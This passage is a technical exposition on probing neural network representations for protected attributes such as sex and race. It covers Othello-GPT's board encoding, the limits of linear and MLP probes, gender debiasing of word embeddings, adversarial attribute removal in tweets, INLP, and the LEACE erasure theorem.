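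Barez and colleagues warn that an expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise when the information is absent. They attribute this illusion to small test sets.

A probe's success is weaker evidence about the network when the probe is more powerful. If a representation preserves its input, a large enough probe with enough data can compute from the vectors whatever it could have computed from the application itself. The result may therefore show the auditor only that applications reveal sex. To see how much of the result depends on what the network learned, the auditor could train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and another classifier directly on the applications.

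*Excess Separability* (2026), which probes language models for signs that they saw test questions during training, requires two controls. One is a task with randomised labels, and the other is the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. An audit for sex or race also compares two groups, so it could use the same controls.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), MLP probes trained to decode an object's colour from the vectors of six language models all failed a selectivity check, because control probes matched or beat them. The probes had looked successful because the right answer was among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing them all. On another task, naming the category to which a thing belongs, the real probe reached at least 93% and the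 control at most 20% in two versions of the model Gemma, which is much better evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and being cautious when an MLP succeeds after a linear probe has failed. They consider probing a proper way to audit for sensitive information, but not to conclude that a property is missing because a probe's accuracy is low.

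How often this caution matters depends on how often networks store information nonlinearly, which researchers disagree about. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence of nonlinear encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causally active variable nonlinearly. The clearer cases came from smaller networks, including recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and, more controversially, a GPT model trained on the board game Othello.

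## A board-game model whose board seemed to be encoded only nonlinearly

Two teams probed the same Othello model and drew opposite conclusions. In 2022, one team could read the board position from the network's vectors with MLP probes but not with linear probes. A year later, another team changed the labels and could then read the position almost perfectly with linear probes.

### The first study

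In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the network never saw the board, the colours or the rules. It has eight layers, vectors of 512 coordinates and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and only 0.01% afterwards. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a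 copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time and MLP probes only 1.7%. On an untrained network, the best error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for MLP probes. The MLP probes' low error on the trained network therefore depended on something the network had learned.

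The linear probes had recovered very little about colour. About 47% of the squares held a disc. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognised every occupied square and guessed its colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is not much worse than the linear probes' 20.4%.

To test whether the network used its representation of the board, the researchers edited its vectors. They chose a position and a square, used gradient descent to change the vector until the MLP probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12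 errors with the edits and 2.68 without them. The edits also worked on positions that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). Li and colleagues concluded that the network used its representation of the board, and that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and theirs

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, noticed that some of the network's neurons fired on every other move. One of them seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This makes sense because a network that predicts both players' moves only needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same.

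Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. They used the same trained network as the first study, which Wattenberg had also worked on. With the old labels, the best linear probe was 75.0% accurate and the best MLP probe 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy with the new labels, and reports that a linear probe using them succeeds even on a single-layer version of the model.

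The new probes also passed an intervention test. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the vector at each layer. The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. When they added the "empty" direction to remove a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 with no intervention.

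Both kinds of intervention worked, despite coming with different accounts of how the network stores the board, because the turn is fixed in any single position, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. The first team's edits were good evidence that the network used the board, but they could not show whether "black" and "white" or "mine" and "theirs" better suited its representation. Better evidence for "mine" and "theirs" is that Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that attend only to one player's moves or only to the other's.

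The network can also find legal moves without relying on its encoding of the board. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Interventions on the board still worked in this half, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988.

### How the signal for "black" cancels

Let M be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let T be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when M and T are equal, which is the structure of the earlier two-coordinate example. The table shows one square over two consecutive turns, first for a black disc and then for a white disc, where the disc keeps its color across both turns.

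| Disc | About to move | M | T | M × T | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | w + u + b |
| black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | −w − u + b |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | −w + u + b |
| white | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | w − u + b |

Here w and u are the probe's weights on M and T. For any weights, the two scores for the black disc average b, and so do the two scores for the white disc. If the four cases are equally common, no linear probe on M and T has a lower log-loss than giving every disc a 50% chance of being black.

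The cancellation disappears if the probe is trained on only one player's turns. When Black is about to move, T is always +1 and M alone gives the colour. When White is about to move, M gives it with the opposite sign. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained separate probes for the colour of each disc on odd and even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. An MLP probe can combine M and T without this split, and Nanda suspects the original MLP probes did this.

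As a stricter baseline, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that included who had placed each disc and how long ago, but not the resulting flips. This baseline identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy, better than the linear probe's 74.5% on the network's vectors. For "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 98.6%. So only the probe trained on the new labels shows that the network has computed the flips.

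### Labels for protected attributes

A linear probe tests one labelling of an attribute at a time. If the probe fails, a related variable may still be easy to read, and the original attribute may follow from that variable combined with other information in the vector.

A hiring model could produce the same pattern as Othello-GPT. Suppose it learned from past decisions to record whether an applicant's sex is the usual one for the job. A high value would then indicate a woman among nursing applicants and a man among engineering applicants. In a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the two signals would cancel, and a linear probe for sex would do no better than chance, even if the representation also recorded occupation. Separate linear probes for each occupation could predict sex, but their weights would have opposite signs.

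A linear probe can also miss an attribute because the labels are too coarse. For example, a coordinate might be 0 for members of a majority ethnic group, −1 for members of one minority group and +1 for members of another minority group of equal size. A linear probe for "minority" on this coordinate gains nothing in log-loss, because the minority and majority averages are both 0. But a linear probe for either minority group alone can be perfect. Age has the same problem if the vector records it along a line and the label is "middle-aged", because the people without the label are at both ends.

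Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white, for example, seem the natural categories to a person looking at an Othello board. They also consider a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

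An auditor can't try every possible label, but a large accuracy gap between an MLP probe and a linear one is a useful warning that the model may encode a simpler variable linearly. In Othello-GPT the gap was almost 24 percentage points. Auditors can look for such a variable by probing subgroups separately, as Nanda did with odd and even moves, but they should confirm anything they find on new data.

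### The case for linear probes

A powerful probe may itself compute the variable it is meant to detect. This is the concern behind control tasks and linear alignment maps, and Othello-GPT illustrates it. Nanda points out that, in the extreme case, such a probe could recover the list of moves from the vector and compute the board from them. The actual MLP probes were far weaker, as their failure on the untrained network shows, but they could still combine "mine" with whose turn it was. A linear probe cannot do even this, so its success is better evidence that the network computed the variable.

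Linear readouts also suit the way transformers work. The vector at each layer is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so a researcher can split a linear score into each part's contribution. Later layers process these vectors mainly by multiplying them by matrices, so they can easily use information stored along a direction.

But a linear probe can also succeed when the input text reveals the attribute. Garg re-examined published probes that predicted users' gender from the vectors of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with up to 94% accuracy. A classifier given only short sequences of words and characters from the conversations reached 92% (95% interval: 89% to 94%). The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal representation of gender.

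### Features that are not single directions

The preference for linear probes usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its common form holds that networks represent features as directions in vector space. The first Othello study seemed to be evidence against this hypothesis, and the second seemed to support it. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted in a discussion with Wattenberg that the MLP probe was doing further computation on a linear representation, while Wattenberg expected a truly nonlinear one.

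*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have made the strong version hard to defend. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while accepting that directions approximate many features well. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is one of the features that are not linear.

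The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that no rotation or shift can split into two independent parts or two parts that never occur together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the seven days arranged in order around a circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the vector for the day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with an average. At least in early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so finding the circle did not show that the model could use it for this task.

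Linear methods can find a circle. Engels and colleagues call their features linear because they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space, and they located the circle with a linear probe that predicted two coordinates. A yes-or-no probe works for some labels but not others. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, a line can separate December, January and February from the rest. But the even-numbered and odd-numbered months both average to the centre, so a linear probe for "even-numbered month" gets no improvement in log-loss from those two coordinates.

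Researchers have since found more complicated shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that most of the open models studied, which had around 100 billion parameters, contain a map of the night sky on a curved surface, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes curved arrangements for several concepts that vary continuously, and reports that moving a vector along them changed the model's descriptions of colours and temperatures smoothly. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) proposes a weaker hypothesis to fit such cases, in which a vector is a sum of points from many nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are single directions.

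However, the shape alone can be misleading. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the positions between two days on the weekday circle, for instance to represent a time late on Monday. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

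Linear probes would fail more completely on some other encodings. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. If the vectors for two values of an attribute were spread evenly over spheres with the same centre, their averages would be identical, and a linear probe could not achieve a lower log-loss than a constant guess.

Lee and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a feature is linearly represented specify the model, layer, feature and data, and set a tolerance for the linear readout's error. For example, Park and colleagues found a linear direction for gender in the final layer of LLaMA-2 7B, using pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using whole sentences about people such as nurses. A linear direction for gender in one of these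 settings does not imply one in the other.

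## Gender in word embeddings and race in tweets after attempts to remove them

Researchers also use probes to check whether a protected attribute has been removed from a representation. In 2016, one team deleted a gender direction from word embeddings. In 2018, another team tested networks trained to hide the race, gender and age of people who write tweets. Each method passed its own test, but other classifiers then recovered part of the attribute.

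### Deleting one direction

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding with 300 coordinates per word, learned from Google News articles. Differences between its vectors capture relationships between words. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

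The researchers found a direction for gender by taking ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracting one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses, as in "man the station". The researchers therefore used the top principal component of the differences, the direction that explained most of their variance. Later papers often describe this direction, g, as simply "he" minus "she".

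If w is a word's vector and both w and g have length 1, the word's gender score is w·g. The procedure removes this component from every word that is not gendered by definition and rescales the result to length 1:

new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The new vector has a gender score of exactly zero. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. Since "babysit" now has no component along g, it is equally far from both. Before the procedure, the average size of the gender score across 327 occupations was 0.08. By this measure, the procedure completely removes bias from the neutral words.

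Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to one another. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured how much of the similarity between two words depends on g:

β(w, v) = (w·v − w′·v′) / (w·v)

Here w′ and v′ are the vectors with the gender component removed. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. After the procedure, the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball–football line no longer included "receptionist" but still included "bookkeeper".

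### Recovering gender from the other directions

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined how much of this indirect association remained. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and labelled the others male or female according to their gender scores in the original embedding. The attribute is thus a word's association with gender, not a person's sex.

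Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and split their debiased vectors into two clusters with k-means, which doesn't use labels. The clusters matched the original labels for 92.5% of the words. The researchers also trained a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries, on 1,000 strongly gendered words. It correctly labelled 88.88% of 4,000 other words.

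They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, a method Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. It trains an embedding from scratch and is designed to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop. The table compares each debiased embedding with its ordinary counterpart.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
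| Kernel classifier, 4,000 new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of gender score with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of gender score with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The last two rows concern each word's nearest neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of these neighbours had been male-associated in the original embedding and correlated that count with the word's original gender score. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

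Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that debiasing leaves the distances between most words almost unchanged. The squared distance between two words is the sum of two parts:

squared distance = (w·g − v·g)² + squared distance in the other 299 dimensions

Suppose two occupations are a distance of 1 apart and have gender scores of 0.08 and −0.08, the average size. Removing the gender component reduces the squared distance by only 0.16², or 0.0256. After rescaling, the words are 0.99 apart. Strongly gendered words move more, but even a large β can accompany a small change in distance. For example, if the similarity of two words falls by two thirds, from 0.15 to 0.05, the distance between them rises only from 1.30 to 1.38.

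The other 299 dimensions can together contain a strong signal even if each contributes little. Suppose 25 independent coordinates each separate male and female words by half a standard deviation, with normal distributions of equal spread. A single coordinate classifies the words with 60% accuracy. The sum of all 25 separates the groups by 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 standard deviations, which raises accuracy to 89%.

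Gonen and Goldberg say the 2016 method succeeds in removing the gender direction. They think that direction is a good indicator of a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

### A fixed direction is a weaker test than a linear probe

The gender score w·g is the output of a linear probe with fixed weights. A linear probe fitted to the debiased vectors could have different weights and use the other 299 dimensions. In terms of V-information, predictors that use only w·g are a small subset of the linear family, so they can extract no gender information from the debiased words even when linear probes can extract a lot.

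Gonen and Goldberg did not report a refitted linear probe, but their clustering result suggests that one would have succeeded. K-means with two clusters assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is linear. The algorithm therefore found, without labels, a linear rule that separated the 1,000 words with 92.5% accuracy. The kernel classifier's 88.88% accuracy doesn't by itself show that a linear probe would succeed, because that classifier can also use nonlinear information. The debiased embeddings are better evidence that testing a single direction is too narrow, although they are sometimes cited as a case where a linear test missed a nonlinear encoding.

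The accuracy figures apply to strongly gendered words. The kernel classifier used 5,000 of the vocabulary's 26,189 words, and accuracy would probably be lower for the rest. The classifiers may also have relied on topic. The most male words included "rookie" and "training_camp", and the most female ones included "petite" and "breastfeeding", so a classifier could do well by recognising sports vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

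The results therefore show that the debiased vectors still carry information about gender associations, but not that they contain a separate feature for gender. Gonen and Goldberg's main worry does not depend on such a feature. A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour words associated with men and extend that preference to similar words, even without access to the applicant's gender.

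### Training a network against an adversary

Adversarial training is meant to keep an attribute out of a representation while the network is still learning, without fixing a direction in advance. A second classifier learns to predict the attribute from the representation, and the network learns to make those predictions fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tests how well this works on tweets.

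Their network had three parts. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, a task classifier used the vector to predict something harmless, and an adversary tried to predict a protected attribute from the same vector. In each step of training:

1. The encoder processes a batch of tweets, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. Each classifier adjusts its own weights to reduce its own loss.
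3. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the task classifier's loss and increase the adversary's.

The last step uses a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the vector on unchanged. When the adversary's gradient, which gives the direction of change that would reduce its loss, comes back towards the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder therefore moves in the direction that makes the adversary worse, and in effect minimises

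task loss − λ × adversary loss

One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, as judged from its emojis, which the researchers then deleted. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user. For race, they used an existing collection in which an algorithm had estimated each author's race from location and wording. They kept tweets in African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors, so "race" here largely means dialect. Gender and age came from the profiles of 436 Twitter users, with age split into 18–34 and 35 or over. All groups were the same size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

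Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent. For comparison, the third column gives the accuracy of a network trained from the start to predict the attribute from tweets.

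| Task | Attribute | Network trained on the attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The representations encoded all three attributes, although the tasks did not require them. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for race in the sentiment task, but only 1.6 of 10.1 points for gender. During training, the adversary's accuracy had stayed around 50% in every setting.

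For sentiment and race, the adversary was 49.0% accurate after 50 passes through the training data, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same vectors. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the attacker was 12 standard errors above 50%, which chance cannot explain. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. The figures for gender and age are less certain than the number of tweets suggests, because the tweets came from only 436 people. An attacker could also have recognised individual writers unless the split kept each person's tweets together.

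An accuracy of 56.0% guarantees only about 0.01 bits of information about race, and 59.7% about 0.03 bits. But some tweets can reveal much more than the average. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random starts, at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. They consistently classified a tweet beginning "Naw im cool" as African-American English and one about doing Spanish homework for two hours as Standard American English. The 946 tweets contained rarer words than the tweets the attackers disagreed on. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appear too seldom in training for the adversary to remove their association with race.

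### Why the adversary was at chance

The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, so the attacker did not succeed by being a more powerful classifier. But the attacker trained on frozen vectors, while the adversary trained on the output of an encoder that was continually updated to make the adversary's predictions worse.

A one-dimensional example illustrates how this can go wrong. Let the encoder output s for one group and −s for the other, and let the adversary multiply this number by a weight a and guess the group from the sign. The adversary is always right when a and s have the same sign and always wrong when they have opposite signs. Near zero, its log-loss falls roughly in proportion to a × s. Each small training step therefore changes a in proportion to s, and changes s in proportion to −a:

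change in a ∝ s

change in s ∝ −a

With small enough steps, the point (a, s) moves around a circle. The adversary is right for half of training and wrong for the other half, so its average accuracy is 50%. The encoder never removes the attribute, because s is zero only for an instant each time it changes sign. At almost any moment, a new classifier trained on the frozen output would be 100% accurate.

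The adversary's accuracy in the tweet experiment stayed near 50% instead of alternating between 0% and 100%, so this explanation doesn't fully account for that result. Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising. They tested whether the encoder had removed the attributes only from the tweets it trained on, leaving them detectable in new tweets. But attackers trained on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested on the other 10% still reached accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and attribute.

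They also tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer to between 500 and 8,000 units did not help with sentiment and race. For age, 500 units reduced the attacker's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Using five adversaries gave the best result for sentiment and race, with the attacker's accuracy at 54.8%. With ten adversaries, or with λ set to 5, the network could not learn to predict sentiment.

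In a more realistic dataset, the protected attribute is correlated with the task. Elazar and Goldberg simulated this by giving one race 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it could not guess race from sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. It rose to 70.8% with two adversaries but fell to 58.6% with five.

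Removing information can also reduce accuracy on the main task. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7% with the standard adversary. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that some such trade-off is unavoidable if the goal is to hide everything except the task label. A representation that is very useful for the task must allow someone to infer some other attribute. That attribute need not be race or gender, so the theorem does not rule out hiding one chosen attribute.

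Elazar and Goldberg prove that if the representation leaves the odds of each group at exactly 50:50, the network's predictions satisfy demographic parity, meaning that both groups receive each prediction equally often. The 50:50 condition requires the vector to be fully independent of the attribute. An adversary's accuracy of 49.0% does not establish this independence, and in this experiment the attacker's results showed that it did not hold.

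### Changing the family of classifiers

Even a well-trained adversary protects only against classifiers like itself. Xu and colleagues point out that adversarial methods for fair representations minimise V-information for whichever family the adversary belongs to, and that this need not reduce it for other families. They tested three:

- **Family A** predicts the attribute from a weighted vote of the training examples, with weights that depend on their distance from the new vector.
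- **Family B** consists of neural networks with two layers.
- **Family C** consists of neural networks with three layers and a slightly different activation function.

They used three datasets common in fairness research. The protected attribute was gender in the Adult census data, age in the German credit data, and one of 18 combinations of age and gender in the Heritage Health data. For each dataset, they trained a representation against each family and then attacked every representation with every family. This gives a three-by-three matrix, with a row for each attacking family and a column for each family used in training.

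An attacker usually extracted the least information about the attribute from the representation trained to resist its own family. In one example, Xu and colleagues trained a representation against family A, and this spread the groups more evenly through the space. A two-layer network from family B could still predict the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857.

The difference between the families easily explains this result, since a neural network can find patterns that a vote by distance misses. It does not explain why a two-layer network would succeed against a representation trained to resist three-layer networks. A three-layer network with enough units can compute anything that a two-layer network can, so if the two-layer network succeeds, the training has left information that a three-layer network could also have found. As with the tweets, the adversary did not find the best classifier in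 its own family.

### Reasons for a result at chance

The experiments so far suggest at least six reasons a classifier might fail to predict a protected attribute, and only the first is that the attribute is absent from the representation.

- **The vector and the attribute are independent.** This is the case if a prompt contains no clue to its writer's sex, for example.
- **The family of classifiers cannot read the encoding.** Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed for this reason. A richer family or different labels can help.
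- **The test fixed its weights in advance.** A gender score of zero rules out information along one direction only. Fitting a new linear probe to the edited vectors is an inexpensive check.
- **The classifier was not the best in its family.** An adversary may have been chasing a moving encoder, and any classifier can suffer from a poor random start. The remedy is to freeze the representation and train several new classifiers on it.
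- **There was too little evidence.** A small test set, or one in which few texts mention the attribute, can hide a real signal. An auditor should work out the smallest effect that the test could have detected.
- **The measure missed the signal.** Log-loss, for example, can show no gain when a classifier ranks people well but is overconfident.

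## Linear erasure and a vision model that recovers what was erased

Deleting a single gender direction from word embeddings left gender readable from the other directions. In 2020, researchers extended the idea by training a new linear probe after each deletion and deleting the direction it used. In 2023, another team found a formula that achieves the same result in one step. Both methods are designed to make linear probes fail, so they are a good way to find out what can remain in a representation when that happens.

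### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call their method iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector x its component along w, which gives x − (x·w)w / ‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the new vectors, and continue until a classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

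The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors for which w·x is zero. Step 2 moves each vector to the nearest point in this set, so the old classifier now gives every vector the same score. The next classifier has to use a direction perpendicular to w, because the training vectors no longer have a component along w. If its weights start at zero, they stay perpendicular to w, since training makes them a weighted sum of those vectors. For a two-valued attribute, each round therefore removes one dimension. All the rounds combine into a single matrix, which a user can apply to new vectors without knowing anyone's attribute.

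Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on GloVe word embeddings, labelling words male or female by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before the procedure and was 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of removing directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

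An MLP with one hidden layer still labelled the words with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used on earlier debiased embeddings, did no better than chance. Both classifiers are nonlinear, so one such classifier's failure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. The words' neighbours also changed little. For professions, the correlation between a word's original gender score and the gender associations of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

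The researchers then used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They trained classifiers to predict the profession from three representations: word counts, a sum of fastText word vectors, and a vector from BERT's last layer. To measure bias, for each profession they took the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly and subtracted the corresponding share of men. The root mean square of these differences over all professions gives the typical size of the gap.

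| | Word counts | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy, before INLP | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Profession accuracy, after INLP | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| Typical gap, before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Typical gap, after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women, before | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women, after | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.470 |

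For BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by nearly six points. The classifier still tended to do better on women in professions with many women, though this tendency was weaker than before.

Some gap is to be expected because INLP does not directly minimize it. The gap compares men and women within one profession, and gender can still be predictable among nurses even when it is unpredictable across all biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to account for this by training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. They also warn that attributes "are not protected under non-linear classifiers", and that the method may correlate with fairness measures but does not ensure them.

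### The equal-means theorem

INLP needed 300 rounds for BERT's biography vectors, partly because the weight vector of the best linear classifier usually does not point along the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

Suppose two groups each have two normally distributed coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The group averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. The best linear classifier is 80% accurate. Its weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. Projecting out this weight vector leaves 62% of the difference between the averages, and a new linear classifier is then 59% accurate. Deleting the first coordinate, which is the direction of the difference, would have reduced accuracy to 50% in one step.

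Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the group averages are all that matters. They say that a representation R *linearly guards* an attribute Z if no linear predictor of Z from R has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if its average over several scores is never below its value at the average score. This property is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for log-loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines. For an attribute with two values, their theorem is:

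**R linearly guards Z if and only if E[R | Z = 1] = E[R | Z = 0].**

*Equal means imply guardedness.* Suppose both groups have the same mean vector μ. Take any linear score s = w·R + b and any convex loss L(s, z). Within each group, Jensen's inequality gives

E[L(s, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[s | Z = z], z) = L(w·μ + b, z)

The number c = w·μ + b is the same for both groups. Averaging over the groups gives

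E[L(s, Z)] ≥ E[L(c, Z)]

The right-hand side is the expected loss of a predictor that gives everyone the score c. Every linear predictor therefore has an expected loss at least as high as that of some constant predictor, so none can beat the best constant predictor.

*Guardedness implies equal means.* It is enough to look at log-loss. Let p be the share of people with Z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two group means. The best constant assigns everyone the probability p. If the weights now move slightly away from zero, the expected log-loss changes at a rate proportional to

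E[(p − Z)R] = p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

If the means differ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step against it gives a linear predictor with a lower loss than the best constant predictor. That contradicts guardedness, so the means must be equal.

The quantity p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) is also the covariance between R and Z. Linear guardedness is therefore equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and every coordinate of the vector. Belrose and colleagues prove the theorem for attributes with any number of categories, where the condition is that all groups have the same mean.

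This explains several of the earlier failures. In the two-coordinate example, both groups average (0, 0). In Othello-GPT, the signals for a black disc on Black's turn and on White's turn nearly cancel, so the averages for black and white discs are close together.

The theorem also implies that a logistic regression with enough data achieves a lower log-loss than a constant prediction exactly when the two groups' average vectors differ. In an unedited network, the averages of two large groups of people will rarely be exactly equal, so with enough data a linear probe should find a trace of most attributes that affect the input. A result at chance usually means that the trace was too small to detect with the sample used.

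### The LEACE formula

Many linear maps make the group means equal. Belrose and colleagues derive the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. They call it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
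2. Find the part of each whitened vector that lies along the directions that covary with the attribute.
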